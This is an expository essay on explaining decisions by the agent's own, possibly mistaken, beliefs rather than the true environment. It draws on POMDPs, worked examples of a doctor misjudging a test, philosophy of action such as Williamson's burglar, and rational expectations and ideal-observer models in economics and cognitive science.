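# Subjective and Objective Models of Behaviour: Explaining Decisions by What the Agent Believes

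## What does it mean to explain behaviour by the agent's own model?

A model of behaviour is a formal account of why an agent, usually a person or an animal, chooses one action over another. Economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists build such models, mostly from records of what the agent observed and what it then did. Most of these models specify what the agent wants and what it believes. In an objective model, the researcher computes the agent's beliefs from the environment, meaning the process that actually produces events and observations. In a subjective model, the researcher assumes the agent has its own, possibly mistaken, model of the environment and tries to infer that model from the agent's behaviour.

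The choice matters because action depends on both beliefs and wants. A researcher who gets the beliefs wrong will usually compensate by attributing odd wants or poor judgement to the agent. Psychologists call an agent whose internal model mirrors the environment perfectly an ideal observer. In *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models*, Török, Nagy and colleagues (2022) warn that a researcher who substitutes the ideal observer for a person's own internal model can misread the computations behind that person's decisions. A medical example shows how this happens.

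### A doctor and an imperfect test

A doctor screens patients for a disease that half of them have. She can test each patient as often as she likes, and after each result she either clears the patient as healthy or tests again. The test comes back negative for 80% of healthy patients and 40% of sick ones, and results are independent given the patient's condition. The doctor is right about the figure for healthy patients but thinks that only 20% of sick patients test negative, so she trusts the test too much. According to her records, she consistently tests again after one negative result and clears the patient after two.

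Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how sure she should be at that point by comparing how likely two negatives are for a healthy patient and for a sick one. A healthy patient gives two negatives with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a sick patient does so with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Since the two kinds of patient are equally common, the probability that the patient is healthy is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16), or 80%. The doctor does the same calculation but believes that a sick patient gives two negatives with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so she arrives at 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

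Each negative result actually doubles the odds of health, because 0.8 is twice 0.4, but under the doctor's model it quadruples them.

| Negative results in a row | Correct probability of health | The doctor's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 94% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 94% | over 99% |

Suppose two researchers study the doctor's records and agree on everything she did. Both want to know her threshold, meaning how sure she must be before she clears someone. The first assumes that her beliefs are correct. On that assumption, she held back at 67% and acted at 80%, so he places the threshold between those two figures. The second uses the doctor's own beliefs, under which she held back at 80% and acted at 94%, and places the threshold between 80% and 94%.

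A researcher can work back from a threshold to the doctor's values. Suppose she gains something from clearing a healthy patient, loses something from clearing a sick one, and counts a further test as neither gain nor loss (a simplification, since another test also provides information). Clearing a patient is then worthwhile once the odds of health exceed the ratio of the loss to the gain. The researcher who assumes her beliefs are correct concludes that clearing a sick patient matters two to four times as much to her as clearing a healthy one. His colleague puts the ratio between four and sixteen. The first researcher therefore describes a doctor who is rather relaxed about missed disease, and the second describes a cautious doctor who trusts a test too much. A hospital would want to know which description is right, because discussing priorities with the doctor won't help if she has misread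 the test's error rate.

The example adapts a simulation from *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023), which developed a method for estimating a decision-maker's beliefs and thresholds from recorded choices. The simulated test was weaker, with a negative result for only 60% of healthy patients, but the doctor made the same mistake about sick ones. Her true threshold, which was set in the simulation, was about 90%. An analysis that first estimated the test's real error rates put the threshold at about 70%, yet still reproduced her habit of stopping after two negatives. With a real doctor, that habit alone would not be enough to show which researcher was right, since the same choices can fit several explanations.

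### Belief, policy and reward

The doctor's problem is a simple case of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of choice over time when the agent cannot see the state of the world directly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot that moves through an office building, sometimes overshoots, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. A POMDP has these parts:

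- a set of states the world can be in (healthy or sick) and a set of actions (clear or test);
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance that the agent observes o after taking action a and arriving in state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), a number for how much the agent values taking action a in state s.

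The agent never sees the state s. It has a belief, b(s), which gives a probability to every possible state. A single best guess would not be enough, because the best action can depend on how uncertain the agent is. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. It may then be sensible to look for a sign on the wall, which an agent that simply assumed the likelier floor would have no reason to do. In this framework, "belief" is a technical term and does not imply conscious thought.

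After each action and observation, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum over s gives the probability that the world is now in s′, given the agent's old belief about the previous state and the action it took. Multiplying by the observation probability then gives more weight to the states that better predict what the agent saw. The denominator, the overall probability of that observation, only makes the new probabilities add up to one. In the doctor's case, nobody falls ill or recovers between tests, so the sum equals the old belief and the formula reduces to the calculation above. If computed correctly, the belief contains all the information from the agent's past that is relevant to the present state.

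Kaelbling and colleagues therefore split the agent into a state estimator, which updates its belief, and a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on that belief. For example, a policy might be to clear a patient who is at least 90% likely to be healthy and otherwise test again. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less.

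"Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains" is about designing controllers, and it states the problem as planning with a "complete and correct model" of the world. That is a reasonable assumption for an engineer who can give the robot that model. A researcher who uses the same mathematics to explain an agent that nobody built has to ask whose transition function T and observation function O belong in the formula.

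One way to explain behaviour by the agent's own model is to give that model its own parameters, separate from the world's. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) uses φ for the parameters of the world, which determine what happens next, and θ for those of the agent's internal model, which determine what the agent concludes and how it acts on that conclusion. The experimenter built the task and so knows φ, but has to infer θ.

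*Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* (Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner, 2024) does the same in a simulation of compulsive handwashing. Its agents are about to cook for guests and can cook, wash their hands or check them. Nine quantities describe the situation, including the chance that a wash succeeds, and each has a true value and a value the agent believes. The error here is in the transition probabilities, whereas the doctor's was in the observation probabilities. Suppose washing works nine times in ten, but an agent with dirty hands believes it works four times in ten. Washing gives no information about whether it worked. If the agent wants to be 90% sure its hands are clean, one wash is enough, but it will calculate that it needs five. In the simulations, too little confidence in washing was the only false belief that reliably distinguished the compulsive agents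 from the others.

### Two assumptions, and three ways to depart from the ideal

An objective model assumes that the agent performs "exactly unbiased inference on a perfectly known model of the environment", an assumption that Hüyük and colleagues state in order to reject. It combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The claim about content is that the agent uses the environment's own T, O and starting belief. The claim about procedure is that the agent combines them exactly as the formula prescribes, without giving any piece of evidence too much or too little weight.

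To see this, keep the doctor and vary how she updates. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a rule that psychologists proposed in the 1960s:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

The agent follows Bayes' rule when γ is 1, under-reacts to news when γ is below 1, and over-reacts when it is above 1. A doctor with γ = 0.5 moves her belief only half as far as she should after each result. If she knows the true error rates, one negative result moves her belief from 50% to 58%, instead of the 67% given by Bayes' rule, and a second moves it to 66%. The table shows her belief after two negatives for each combination of model and updating.

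| | Updates exactly | Moves half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that 40% of sick patients test negative | 80% | 66% |
| Thinks that 20% of sick patients test negative | 94% | 77% |

A doctor who trusts a test too much and is also too slow to revise her beliefs ends up closer to the truth than a doctor who makes only one of these mistakes, because the two errors nearly cancel. An accurate belief therefore doesn't prove that she judges the test correctly or that she updates correctly. Bervoets and colleagues prove a related long-run result, that some non-Bayesian updating does better than Bayes' rule when the agent's model leaves out the truth.

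Faulty updating can look like a faulty model. Imagine a doctor who knows the true error rates but counts every result twice, perhaps because she reads it in both the laboratory's message and the patient's notes. Each negative result then quadruples her odds that the patient is healthy. After two negatives she puts the probability of health at 94%, the same as the mistaken doctor, but their beliefs differ once a positive result arrives. After one negative and one positive, the correct probability is 40%, while the mistaken doctor believes it is 50% and the double-counter believes it is 31%. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, study how the two kinds of error are related in general and when a researcher can rewrite one as the other.

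Errors in updating beliefs can be random rather than biased in one direction. The review *Noise in Cognition* describes an experiment in which people had to combine several uncertain cues to find the correct response. Random noise added after each cue, accumulating over the sequence, could explain almost all of the gap between the participants and an ideal Bayesian.

An agent with perfect beliefs can still choose badly. The doctor may know that a patient is 80% likely to be healthy and want to be 90% sure before she clears anyone, yet clear the patient anyway because the waiting room is full. Or she may plan badly and overlook what she could learn from one more test. Both failings are in her policy, the step from belief to action, rather than in her beliefs.

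An agent can therefore depart from the ideal in three ways: it can use a wrong model correctly, update a right model wrongly, or choose poorly from a good belief. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) combine all three in one framework, with separate terms for imperfect knowledge of the environment, belief updates that stray from Bayes' rule, and suboptimal actions. They point out that most earlier work on inferring goals from behaviour treated the agent as ideal or close to it and inferred only what it valued.

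The departures are hard to tell apart in living people. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) examined why people combine evidence with prior expectations rather well when the prior is a simple bell curve, but badly when it has two peaks. Either they never learn the two-peaked prior properly, or they learn it and cannot calculate with it. To remove the need for learning, the experiment displayed the prior on every trial as a row of a hundred dots, any of which might be the target, together with a noisy cue to the target's position. Twenty-four participants had to guess which dot it was. They fell short of the optimum, but those who faced two-peaked priors did about as well as those who faced bell curves. This suggests that a wrong model was the main problem in the earlier studies. Some variability remained even with the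 prior displayed, and its source was less clear, because the best-fitting account included a random element that could belong to the updating or to the choice.

### Rational without being optimal

If the doctor with the mistaken model has a 90% threshold for clearing a patient and believes this patient is 94% likely to be healthy, then clearing the patient is reasonable given her beliefs. An agent that does what is best by its own beliefs and values is subjectively rational. Kwon and colleagues call such behaviour "rational but not optimal", and offer it as a hypothesis about why animals often seem to perform below their best. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies the idea to people whose actions look like mistakes. These people may misunderstand how their actions affect the environment, but their actions may be close to the best available if the environment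 worked as they believe it does.

The outcomes of the doctor's decisions still depend on the test's real error rate. Of the patients she clears after two negatives, she expects about one in seventeen to be sick, but in fact one in five is. Had she known the real error rate, her own threshold would have required four negatives in a row. Now suppose that she keeps her mistaken belief and her threshold, but orders two further tests after the second negative out of habit. She then does what a well-informed doctor with her values would do, but against her own judgement.

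## Why should an explanation of action start from what the agent believed?

A man wants a gin and tonic. The bottle in front of him contains petrol, but he believes it contains gin, so he mixes some with tonic and drinks it. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), used this case to distinguish whether the man had a reason to drink what was in the bottle from why he drank it. Williams thought it more natural to say that the man had no reason to drink it and only thought he had. But the man drank it because he wanted gin and believed the bottle contained gin. Williams wrote that whether the belief is true or false "cannot alter the form of the explanation", so we would explain his drinking in the same way if he had been right.

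On Williams's account, the man also had a reason to leave the bottle alone, which he didn't know about but would have acted on had he known the facts. That reason doesn't explain anything he did. A researcher who starts from the true contents of the bottle would predict that someone who wants gin will not touch it. When the man drinks, that researcher has to suppose that he likes petrol or doesn't care what he swallows. Williams instead described the man as acting rationally relative to his false belief.

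Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) became the standard account of how such explanations work. An agent who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude (a want, an urge, a sense of duty) towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. In Davidson's example, a man comes home and flips a switch to light the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. He flips the switch because he wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. The prowler has no place in the explanation because the man doesn't know he is there.

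According to the outline in Speaks (2004), *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, the belief and the attitude also cause the action. Davidson argued for this, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, on the ground that people often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one. The doctor with the imperfect test may believe that her patient is healthy and also want to empty her waiting room. Either would be a reason to clear him, but the one she acted on is the one that caused her to do it. Knowing which one it was helps predict her behaviour, because telling her the test's real error rate will change what she does if she cleared him because she trusted the test, but not if she cleared him to empty the waiting room.

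Davidson later saw that it is not enough for a belief and a desire to cause the movement. A climber may want to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and realise that loosening his grip would do it. If this thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, he has not acted on his belief and desire, even though they caused the man to fall.

Decision theory formalises this picture, as Williamson (2022) notes in *Where Did It Come From?*, by replacing beliefs with probabilities and desires with utilities. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that sufficiently orderly choices determine both the probabilities and the utilities.

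### Medicines, charms and bank runs

Sociologists reached a similar view through stranger cases. In 1928 William Isaac Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas described a prisoner who had killed several people who were talking to themselves in the street, because he saw their lips move and thought they were insulting him. Their comment on the case became known as the Thomas theorem, which the American Sociological Association's *William Isaac Thomas* gives as "If men define situations as real, then they are real in their consequences."

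Merton's 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, which opens with the Thomas theorem, describes how a false belief can make itself true. Depositors who wrongly think that a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A researcher who looked only at the bank's final accounts would conclude that the depositors had been right about the bank all along.

Hayek applied the argument to an earlier step, how social scientists classify the things people act on. In "The Facts of the Social Sciences", first read in 1942 and collected in *Individualism and Economic Order*, he pointed out that medicines have no physical property in common, and neither do tools or money. To explain why a person takes something, we should count it as a medicine if that person believes it is one. This is easy to see with a charm that its wearer trusts to protect his life. Hayek held that the same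 logic applies when the observer shares the belief, though it is harder to notice. He concluded that "no superior knowledge the observer may possess" about an object can help to explain the motives of someone who lacks that knowledge.

Hayek was writing about motives, and knowing more than the agent is still useful for explaining other things. A pharmacologist who knows that a medicine is inert can explain why the patient did not recover. She can even help explain why the patient stopped taking it, if the patient noticed the lack of improvement.

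Popper's *The Rationality Principle* (1967) is harder to classify as subjective or objective. Popper thought that social scientists explain an action by describing the agent's situation and adding one general principle, that people act appropriately to their situation. In *The Rationality Principle Idealized*, Miller (2012) takes "situation" to mean the objective situation and reads the principle as an idealization. But Popper distinguished the situation as it was, as the agent saw it, and as the agent could have seen it and perhaps should have. He was willing to explain even a madman's actions as appropriate to the madman's mistaken view of his situation.

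If Popper meant the objective situation, the principle is false, as he admitted with the example of a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space. If he meant the situation as the agent saw it, the principle is much harder to refute, because a researcher can always say that the driver believed a space was about to appear.

### The argument in steps

These writers had different purposes, but the case they share can be put as one argument:

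1. At the moment of choice, what an agent does depends on its beliefs, its values and its way of turning these into action, perhaps with some randomness.
2. The environment can influence these only through what the agent has registered of it, by perceiving it, by learning from others or by inheritance.
3. Two agents with the same beliefs, values and way of choosing will therefore act alike, or with the same probabilities, even in different environments.
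4. Once a researcher has specified all of these, further facts about the environment add nothing to the explanation of that choice.
5. An explanation of a choice should therefore start from the agent's beliefs. The environment comes in to explain where the beliefs came from and how the action turned out.

In the notation of a POMDP, with a for the action, b for the agent's belief and s for the true state, the fourth step is

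P(a | b, s) = P(a | b)

After two negative results, the doctor believes that her patient is 94% likely to be healthy, and she clears him whether he is healthy or sick. Suppose her records showed instead that, among patients with identical test results, she cleared healthy ones more often than sick ones. She must have noticed something else, perhaps the patient's colour, that the researcher left out of the account of her belief, since the disease could not have influenced her decision directly.

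A defender of objective models can accept all five steps and add the empirical claim that the agent's beliefs match the environment. The argument implies that researchers need evidence for this claim.

### The burglar who knew

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) gives the best-known argument that belief is not enough to explain action. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although every hour raises his risk of discovery. Williamson explains this by saying that the burglar knew, when he entered, that there was a diamond in the house. Suppose instead that he had only believed this because someone had told him there was a diamond under the bed. His belief was true, but the only diamond was in a drawer. He would have looked under the bed, found nothing and very likely gone home.

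*Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* (Logins, 2021) defends this argument and quotes a companion case. A visitor is about to knock on your door, and you are tempted not to answer. If he knows that you are in, he will probably take offence, but if he merely believes it, he may conclude from the silence that he was wrong.

Williamson claims only that knowledge at the start makes a person more likely to persist than true belief at the start does. If so, this is a problem for the fourth step, because a fact about the burglar's relation to his environment seems to improve the explanation even after we have said what he believed.

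One reply, in the philosophy blog post *reply to holmen on williamson* (2009), imagines a double of the burglar who has the same conviction, but whose belief has become false through a freak quantum event. The double doesn't know there is a diamond, yet he behaves in exactly the same way. Bernard Molyneux had made a similar argument in 2007, in which someone removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. This burglar might even search for longer, since he can never find it. Logins answers that knowledge can be the right explanation in many cases without being the right one in all of them. That is a fair defence of knowledge as a useful category, but it doesn't affect the third step, because the double is internally the same as the burglar and acts the same way in a different environment.

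Another reply is that the burglar who knows simply believes more firmly, but Williamson rejects this because someone can know a thing without being stubborn or even certain about it. Firmness can also mean different things. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, describes Lottie, who holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets. She thinks her ticket is 99.99% likely to lose and bets accordingly, but she does not believe outright that it will lose, meaning that she is not ready to use that as a premise in her plans. Thinking something very probable is therefore different from being ready to rely on it, and both are different from resisting new evidence, which is what keeps a burglar in the house.

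Some arithmetic makes the failure plain. Two burglars each think it 90% likely that the house contains a diamond. The one with the tip thinks that, if it is there, it is 95% likely to be under the bed. The other thinks it equally likely to be in any of twenty places, including under the bed. Both look there and find nothing. The burglar with the tip is now only 31% confident that there is a diamond in the house:

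(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) = 0.31

The same calculation for the other burglar, with 0.95 in place of 0.05, gives 89.5%. The two burglars were equally confident on the doorstep, so their initial confidence cannot explain why one leaves and the other stays, but the rest of what they believed can. A belief in a POMDP covers every possible state, including where the diamond is, so their beliefs differed from the start.

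This fills a gap in a reply by Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*. They argued that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains the visitor's offence just as well as knowledge does. Logins objects that such a belief must either be stubborn, which the beliefs of people who know often aren't, or have a robust connection to the truth, in which case it seems to be just knowledge. But Magnus and Cohen had already suggested that whatever will make the belief last is present from the start, and that a theory of belief persistence could describe it. For the burglars, it consists of how they spread their probabilities over the hiding places and how they update them. The reply survives in this form because we can describe both without mentioning knowledge. Magnus and Cohen add that people can also lose knowledge. A visitor might know that you are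 in and then forget it or talk himself out of it, so an explanation in terms of knowledge needs a theory of persistence too.

This does not cover one version of the case. Suppose two burglars with identical beliefs enter two houses that each contain a diamond. One house also contains a misleading letter, which suggests that the owner sold the diamond. The burglar who finds the letter leaves and the other stays, although nothing in their minds differed at the front door.

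The letter still affected him only because he read it, so the argument holds for each choice he made. But his beliefs at the door aren't enough to forecast the whole night. In the notation of Kwon and colleagues, a forecast needs both θ, which determines how the burglar responds to what he finds, and φ, the parameters of the world, which determine what he will find. Knowledge predicts persistence because people who know something usually hold beliefs that later evidence won't overturn. A researcher who gives the agent and the environment separate parameters can describe in more detail how the agent's beliefs fit what he will find, and can also describe burglars whose beliefs are wrong.

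Jens Kipper offered a simpler answer in 2018: the burglar searched all night because he went on believing all night. Logins objects that a state can accompany an action without causing it, as digestion accompanies an afternoon walk. The comparison seems unfair, since the burglar's belief at two o'clock comes before he opens a cupboard at five past and guides him to it. But Logins is right that Kipper has changed the question, because Williamson asked what, at the moment the burglar entered, explained the all-night search.

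Williamson has a more general objection to separating minds from environments. He argues that two people could be physically identical inside and still have different beliefs, if the striped animals that one of them calls "tigers" belong to a different species. He also observes that we usually want to explain behaviour described in terms of the outside world, such as why Napoleon invaded Russia. Both points are correct, but neither does much to weaken the case for starting from belief. The doctor and a colleague who use the same test have beliefs about the same disease, and a researcher can compare their probabilities without first deciding what makes a belief refer to that disease. Napoleon's belief that Russia was vulnerable explains why he invaded, whether or not it was true, although a historian needs to know about Russia itself to explain why he retreated.

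### Facts as reasons

Jonathan Dancy's *Practical Reality* (2000) raises a different challenge, arguing that the reasons people act on must be the kind of thing that could count in favour of acting, and that a person's own beliefs rarely are. On this view, when someone takes an umbrella because it is raining, her reason is the rain; she is thinking about the weather, not about her own mind. Dancy's exception is a man who goes to a doctor because he believes that pink rats are living in his shoes. His reason is that he has this belief, whereas if his reason were that there are rats, he would call pest control. *Reasons for Action* (2011) criticises Davidson's account on related grounds, for obscuring the role of the agent's own reasons in explaining what the agent does.

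Dancy is right about what people consider when they decide, and a subjective model can be consistent with this. The doctor assigns probabilities to the patient being sick or well and considers what will happen in each case. Her own state of mind is not one of the possibilities she considers.

False beliefs make it harder to maintain that reasons are facts. The man who drank petrol believing it was gin could not have acted on the fact that it was gin, because it wasn't. Dancy accepts this, and allows an explanation to cite what the agent believed even if it was false, as in "he drank it because, as he supposed, it was gin". This removes most of the disagreement for people who build models, since they have to find out what the man believed whatever they call his reason, and they can't learn this by testing the liquid.

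### Charity and humanity

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so a researcher has to attribute one to the agent. Philosophers of language have worked on a very similar problem. In essays of the 1970s, Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to understand a stranger's language. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, and the interpreter starts out knowing neither.

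A small version of the problem arises when you and a friend watch a ketch sail past and he admires the handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the rear one stands.) Either he has misjudged the position of the mast or he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. Davidson thought the second explanation more plausible if your friend's eyesight is good and the view is clear.

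Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that speakers are right about most things, judged by the interpreter's own beliefs, and works out what their words mean from there. A researcher with an objective model makes the same assumption about an agent to work out what it values.

| | What we observe | What we assume | What we work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | What people say, and when | Their beliefs are mostly true | What their words mean |
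| Objective model | What agents do, and when | Their beliefs follow from the true environment | What they value |

Both methods can also go wrong in the same way, by mistaking a false belief for something else. If your friend really did misjudge the mast, charity leads you to conclude wrongly that he uses words oddly. The researcher who assumed that the doctor understood her test wrongly concluded that she wasn't very concerned about missing disease.

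Davidson's defence of charity does not apply to objective models, however. He held that nobody could be wrong about most things, because a belief counts as being about boats only if it belongs with many true beliefs about boats. The doctor meets this condition easily, since she is right about what patients, diseases and tests are, and wrong about one error rate. Charity allows for her mistake, whereas the objective model requires her to have the right number. Davidson also regarded charity as a condition of understanding anyone at all, while the accuracy of a doctor's figures is an ordinary question of fact.

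Richard Grandy proposed a rival to the principle of charity in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, but he is not a philosopher. The only person with a real martini is a philosopher out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wanted to make Paul's statement true would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy thought it better to attribute to Paul an understandable mistake than a truth he had no way of knowing. His principle of humanity tells interpreters to assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected with each other, and with the world, much as their own are, and so to expect the errors they would make themselves in the other person's place.

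For a researcher, this suggests working out what someone like us would believe after seeing what the agent has seen. If the doctor learned about her test from a leaflet that gave the wrong figure, we would attribute the mistaken belief to her under the principle of humanity. The result is close to Popper's situation as the agent could have seen it, and to Hayek's view of how we understand anyone. We know why a man runs from a falling boulder because we know what we would do. We recognise cowrie shells as someone's money because we already have the idea of money. Hayek accepted that our understanding must shrink as beings become less like us. He thought it makes no sense to speak of a mind where the analogy with ourselves no longer holds. In *Knowledge and Rules*, de Sousa argues that the radical subjectivism of this period created difficulties for Hayek's own programme and was only a stage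 in his thinking.

Hayek's limit would exclude a good deal of research on animals, whose mistakes we may be unable to imagine making. It would also be awkward for people with unusual beliefs. The handwashing cook, who thinks that a wash works only four times in ten, has a belief that few of us share, but her five washes follow from it in a perfectly ordinary way. A researcher can keep the part of humanity that concerns how beliefs lead to actions and drop the requirement that the beliefs be ones we would form ourselves. (Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which predicts agents from the beliefs they ought to have, keeps more of that requirement.)

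If we don't assume that an agent's beliefs are accurate, a single act can fit many different beliefs. A cook who washes her hands five times may doubt that soap and water work well. Or she may know that each wash works nine times in ten, and refuse to start cooking until she is more than 99.99% sure that her hands are clean. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity would choose the second explanation because it gives her accurate beliefs, even though it also gives her extreme standards. One who follows the principle of humanity would first ask whether anything in her experience could have made her doubt soap and water.

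## Why have so many models assumed that agents know the true environment?

People's actions depend on their beliefs, but the standard models in economics, perception research and machine learning compute those beliefs from the true environment. Researchers in these fields adopted this assumption separately and for different purposes. Economists needed a theory of what people expect, psychologists wanted to explain why perception and memory work so well, and computer scientists wanted to infer what people value.

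### Expectations that come true

Pig farmers must decide how many pigs to raise before they know the price. Suppose the price of a pig is $150, minus $1 for every thousand pigs brought to market, and farmers raise 500 pigs for each dollar of the price they expect. If they expect $100, they raise 50,000 pigs and the price is indeed $100.

One year, disease kills many of the pigs and the price rises to $120. Early economic models of such markets assumed that farmers expect the latest price to continue. If they did, they would raise 60,000 pigs the next year and get only $90 each, then cut back to 45,000 and get $105. Their forecasts would be too high one year and too low the next, and they would never notice the pattern.

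Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, complained that such models "do not assume enough rationality". He proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. If farmers expect a price of x, the price will be 150 − x/2, so $100 is the only expectation that comes true. Once the disease has passed, farmers with rational expectations will expect $100, whatever price they got last year.

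More generally, Muth's hypothesis was that firms' subjective probabilities tend to centre on the objective ones, given the same information. Economists now often use a stricter version, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe in a survey of methods for inferring preferences from choices. In the notation of a POMDP, it is

T_agent(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a)

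The left side is the transition probability the agent believes, and the right side is the actual one. Muth's claim was weaker than this equation. He allowed individual firms to disagree and make mistakes, as long as their errors were not strongly correlated, and he did not suppose that the "scratch work of entrepreneurs" looked anything like his equations.

Unlike the error rate of a medical test, a price depends on what people believe. An economist therefore cannot calculate the true probabilities of future prices without assuming something about expectations, and assuming rational expectations determines both together. The depositors in Merton's bank run also have rational expectations, because they expected the bank to fail and their withdrawals made it fail.

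Muth had some evidence for his view. Earlier research had found that farmers' average price forecasts were considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation, although individual farmers disagreed widely. Pig prices also rose and fell in cycles too long to fit the theory that farmers just expect the latest price to continue.

According to the history-of-economics website HET, few economists noticed Muth's paper until Robert Lucas and Leonard Rapping published their own work about a decade later. Lucas then used rational expectations to attack the common view that a government could raise employment by creating more inflation than people expected. If people's expectations are rational, their errors are unpredictable, so no government can reliably exploit them. Lucas also argued that models fitted under one policy can fail under another, because expectations change with the policy. Thomas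 Sargent, another pioneer of the theory, describes rational expectations in his Econlib entry as a "ubiquitous modeling technique" rather than a school of thought.

### Minds adapted to their surroundings

Researchers who study perception often begin by working out the best anyone could do at a task. They list what might be in front of the viewer, measure how often each possibility occurs and what signals it sends to the eye, and use Bayes' rule to find the response that an ideal observer would give. They can use this benchmark without assuming anything about what real people know. If people do worse than the ideal observer, they must be losing information, and researchers can look for where.

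Some researchers use the ideal observer to explain why people see as they do, proposing that the visual system is adapted to the statistics of the world. In 2001, Wilson Geisler and colleagues measured how the edges of objects line up in natural images and used the results to predict how well people pick out contours from clutter.

John Anderson extended this approach to memory and thought in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). He called his method rational analysis. A researcher states the goal of a mental ability, describes the environment it works in, assumes as little as possible about the limits of the mind, and derives the behaviour that would best achieve the goal. Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this to forgetting. They counted how often words reappeared in newspaper headlines, among other sources, and found that the longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was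 to come up again. The decline resembled the way people forget, which suggests that memory keeps available what we are likely to need.

An objective model has an advantage in explaining why an action works, because only the facts can explain this. For Tenenbaum (2006), the aim is to explain how people generalise successfully from very little data without describing the mental processes that make this possible.

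Someone using rational analysis still has to decide which environment to describe. In a well-known reasoning puzzle, people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They should turn over the A and the 7, but many choose the A and the 2. In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater reinterpreted such apparent fallacies as sensible ways to look for information, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. If we suspect that a food causes a rare illness, we learn more by asking sick people what they ate than by asking the many healthy people. Choosing the 2 is like asking the sick people. On this account, people's habits lead to mistakes in the puzzle but suit everyday life, where the things we make rules about are usually rare.

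### Films, poems and pharaohs

The best evidence that people's beliefs can match true frequencies comes from *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006), which asked students to guess quantities such as the total earnings of a film that has taken $10 million so far, or the length of a poem if a friend quotes its fifth line. Two groups, one of 208 students and one of 142, each answered questions about five such quantities. Each student made one guess per quantity, based on one of five starting values.

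Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated the best answers from real records, including the earnings of 5,302 films and the baking times of 619 cakes. If t is the amount so far, the probability of each possible total (at least as large as t) is

P(total | t) ∝ P(total) × 1/total

The first factor is how common that total is in the records. The second is the chance of coming across the film or poem at exactly t, assuming we are equally likely to come across it at any point. The best guess is the median of the resulting distribution, and how it relates to t depends on the kind of quantity.

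| Quantity | Pattern in the records | Best guess of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Human life span | Most are near an average of 75 years | About 75 for a young man, a little above his present age for an old one |
| Film earnings | Many small totals and a few enormous ones | About 1.5 times the earnings so far |
| Pharaoh's reign | Mostly short, with a tail of long ones | The years so far plus about 6.5 |

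Applying the film rule to people would give absurd predictions, such as a ten-year-old girl dying at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112. The students did not make this mistake. Griffiths and Tenenbaum judged the students' median guesses about life spans, film earnings, film running times, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives "indistinguishable" from the best answers. The guesses about cakes were also close. The researchers had not adjusted the calculation to fit the students' answers.

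The students guessed too high for the pharaohs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, which is far too long. Someone who believes this should add about 12.4 years to the reign so far, instead of 6.5. For a pharaoh who has already ruled for 11 years, that gives a total of about 23 years rather than 17 or 18. The objective model, which used the historical record, had failed to predict the students' guesses, but a subjective model that used this mistaken belief matched them closely.

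Even the "correct" answers depended on a choice by the researchers. A blockbuster earns much of its money in its first few days, so we are unlikely to hear about it when it has made only $10 million. Anyone who took this into account would guess a lower total for the film, and the students' guesses would look too high by comparison.

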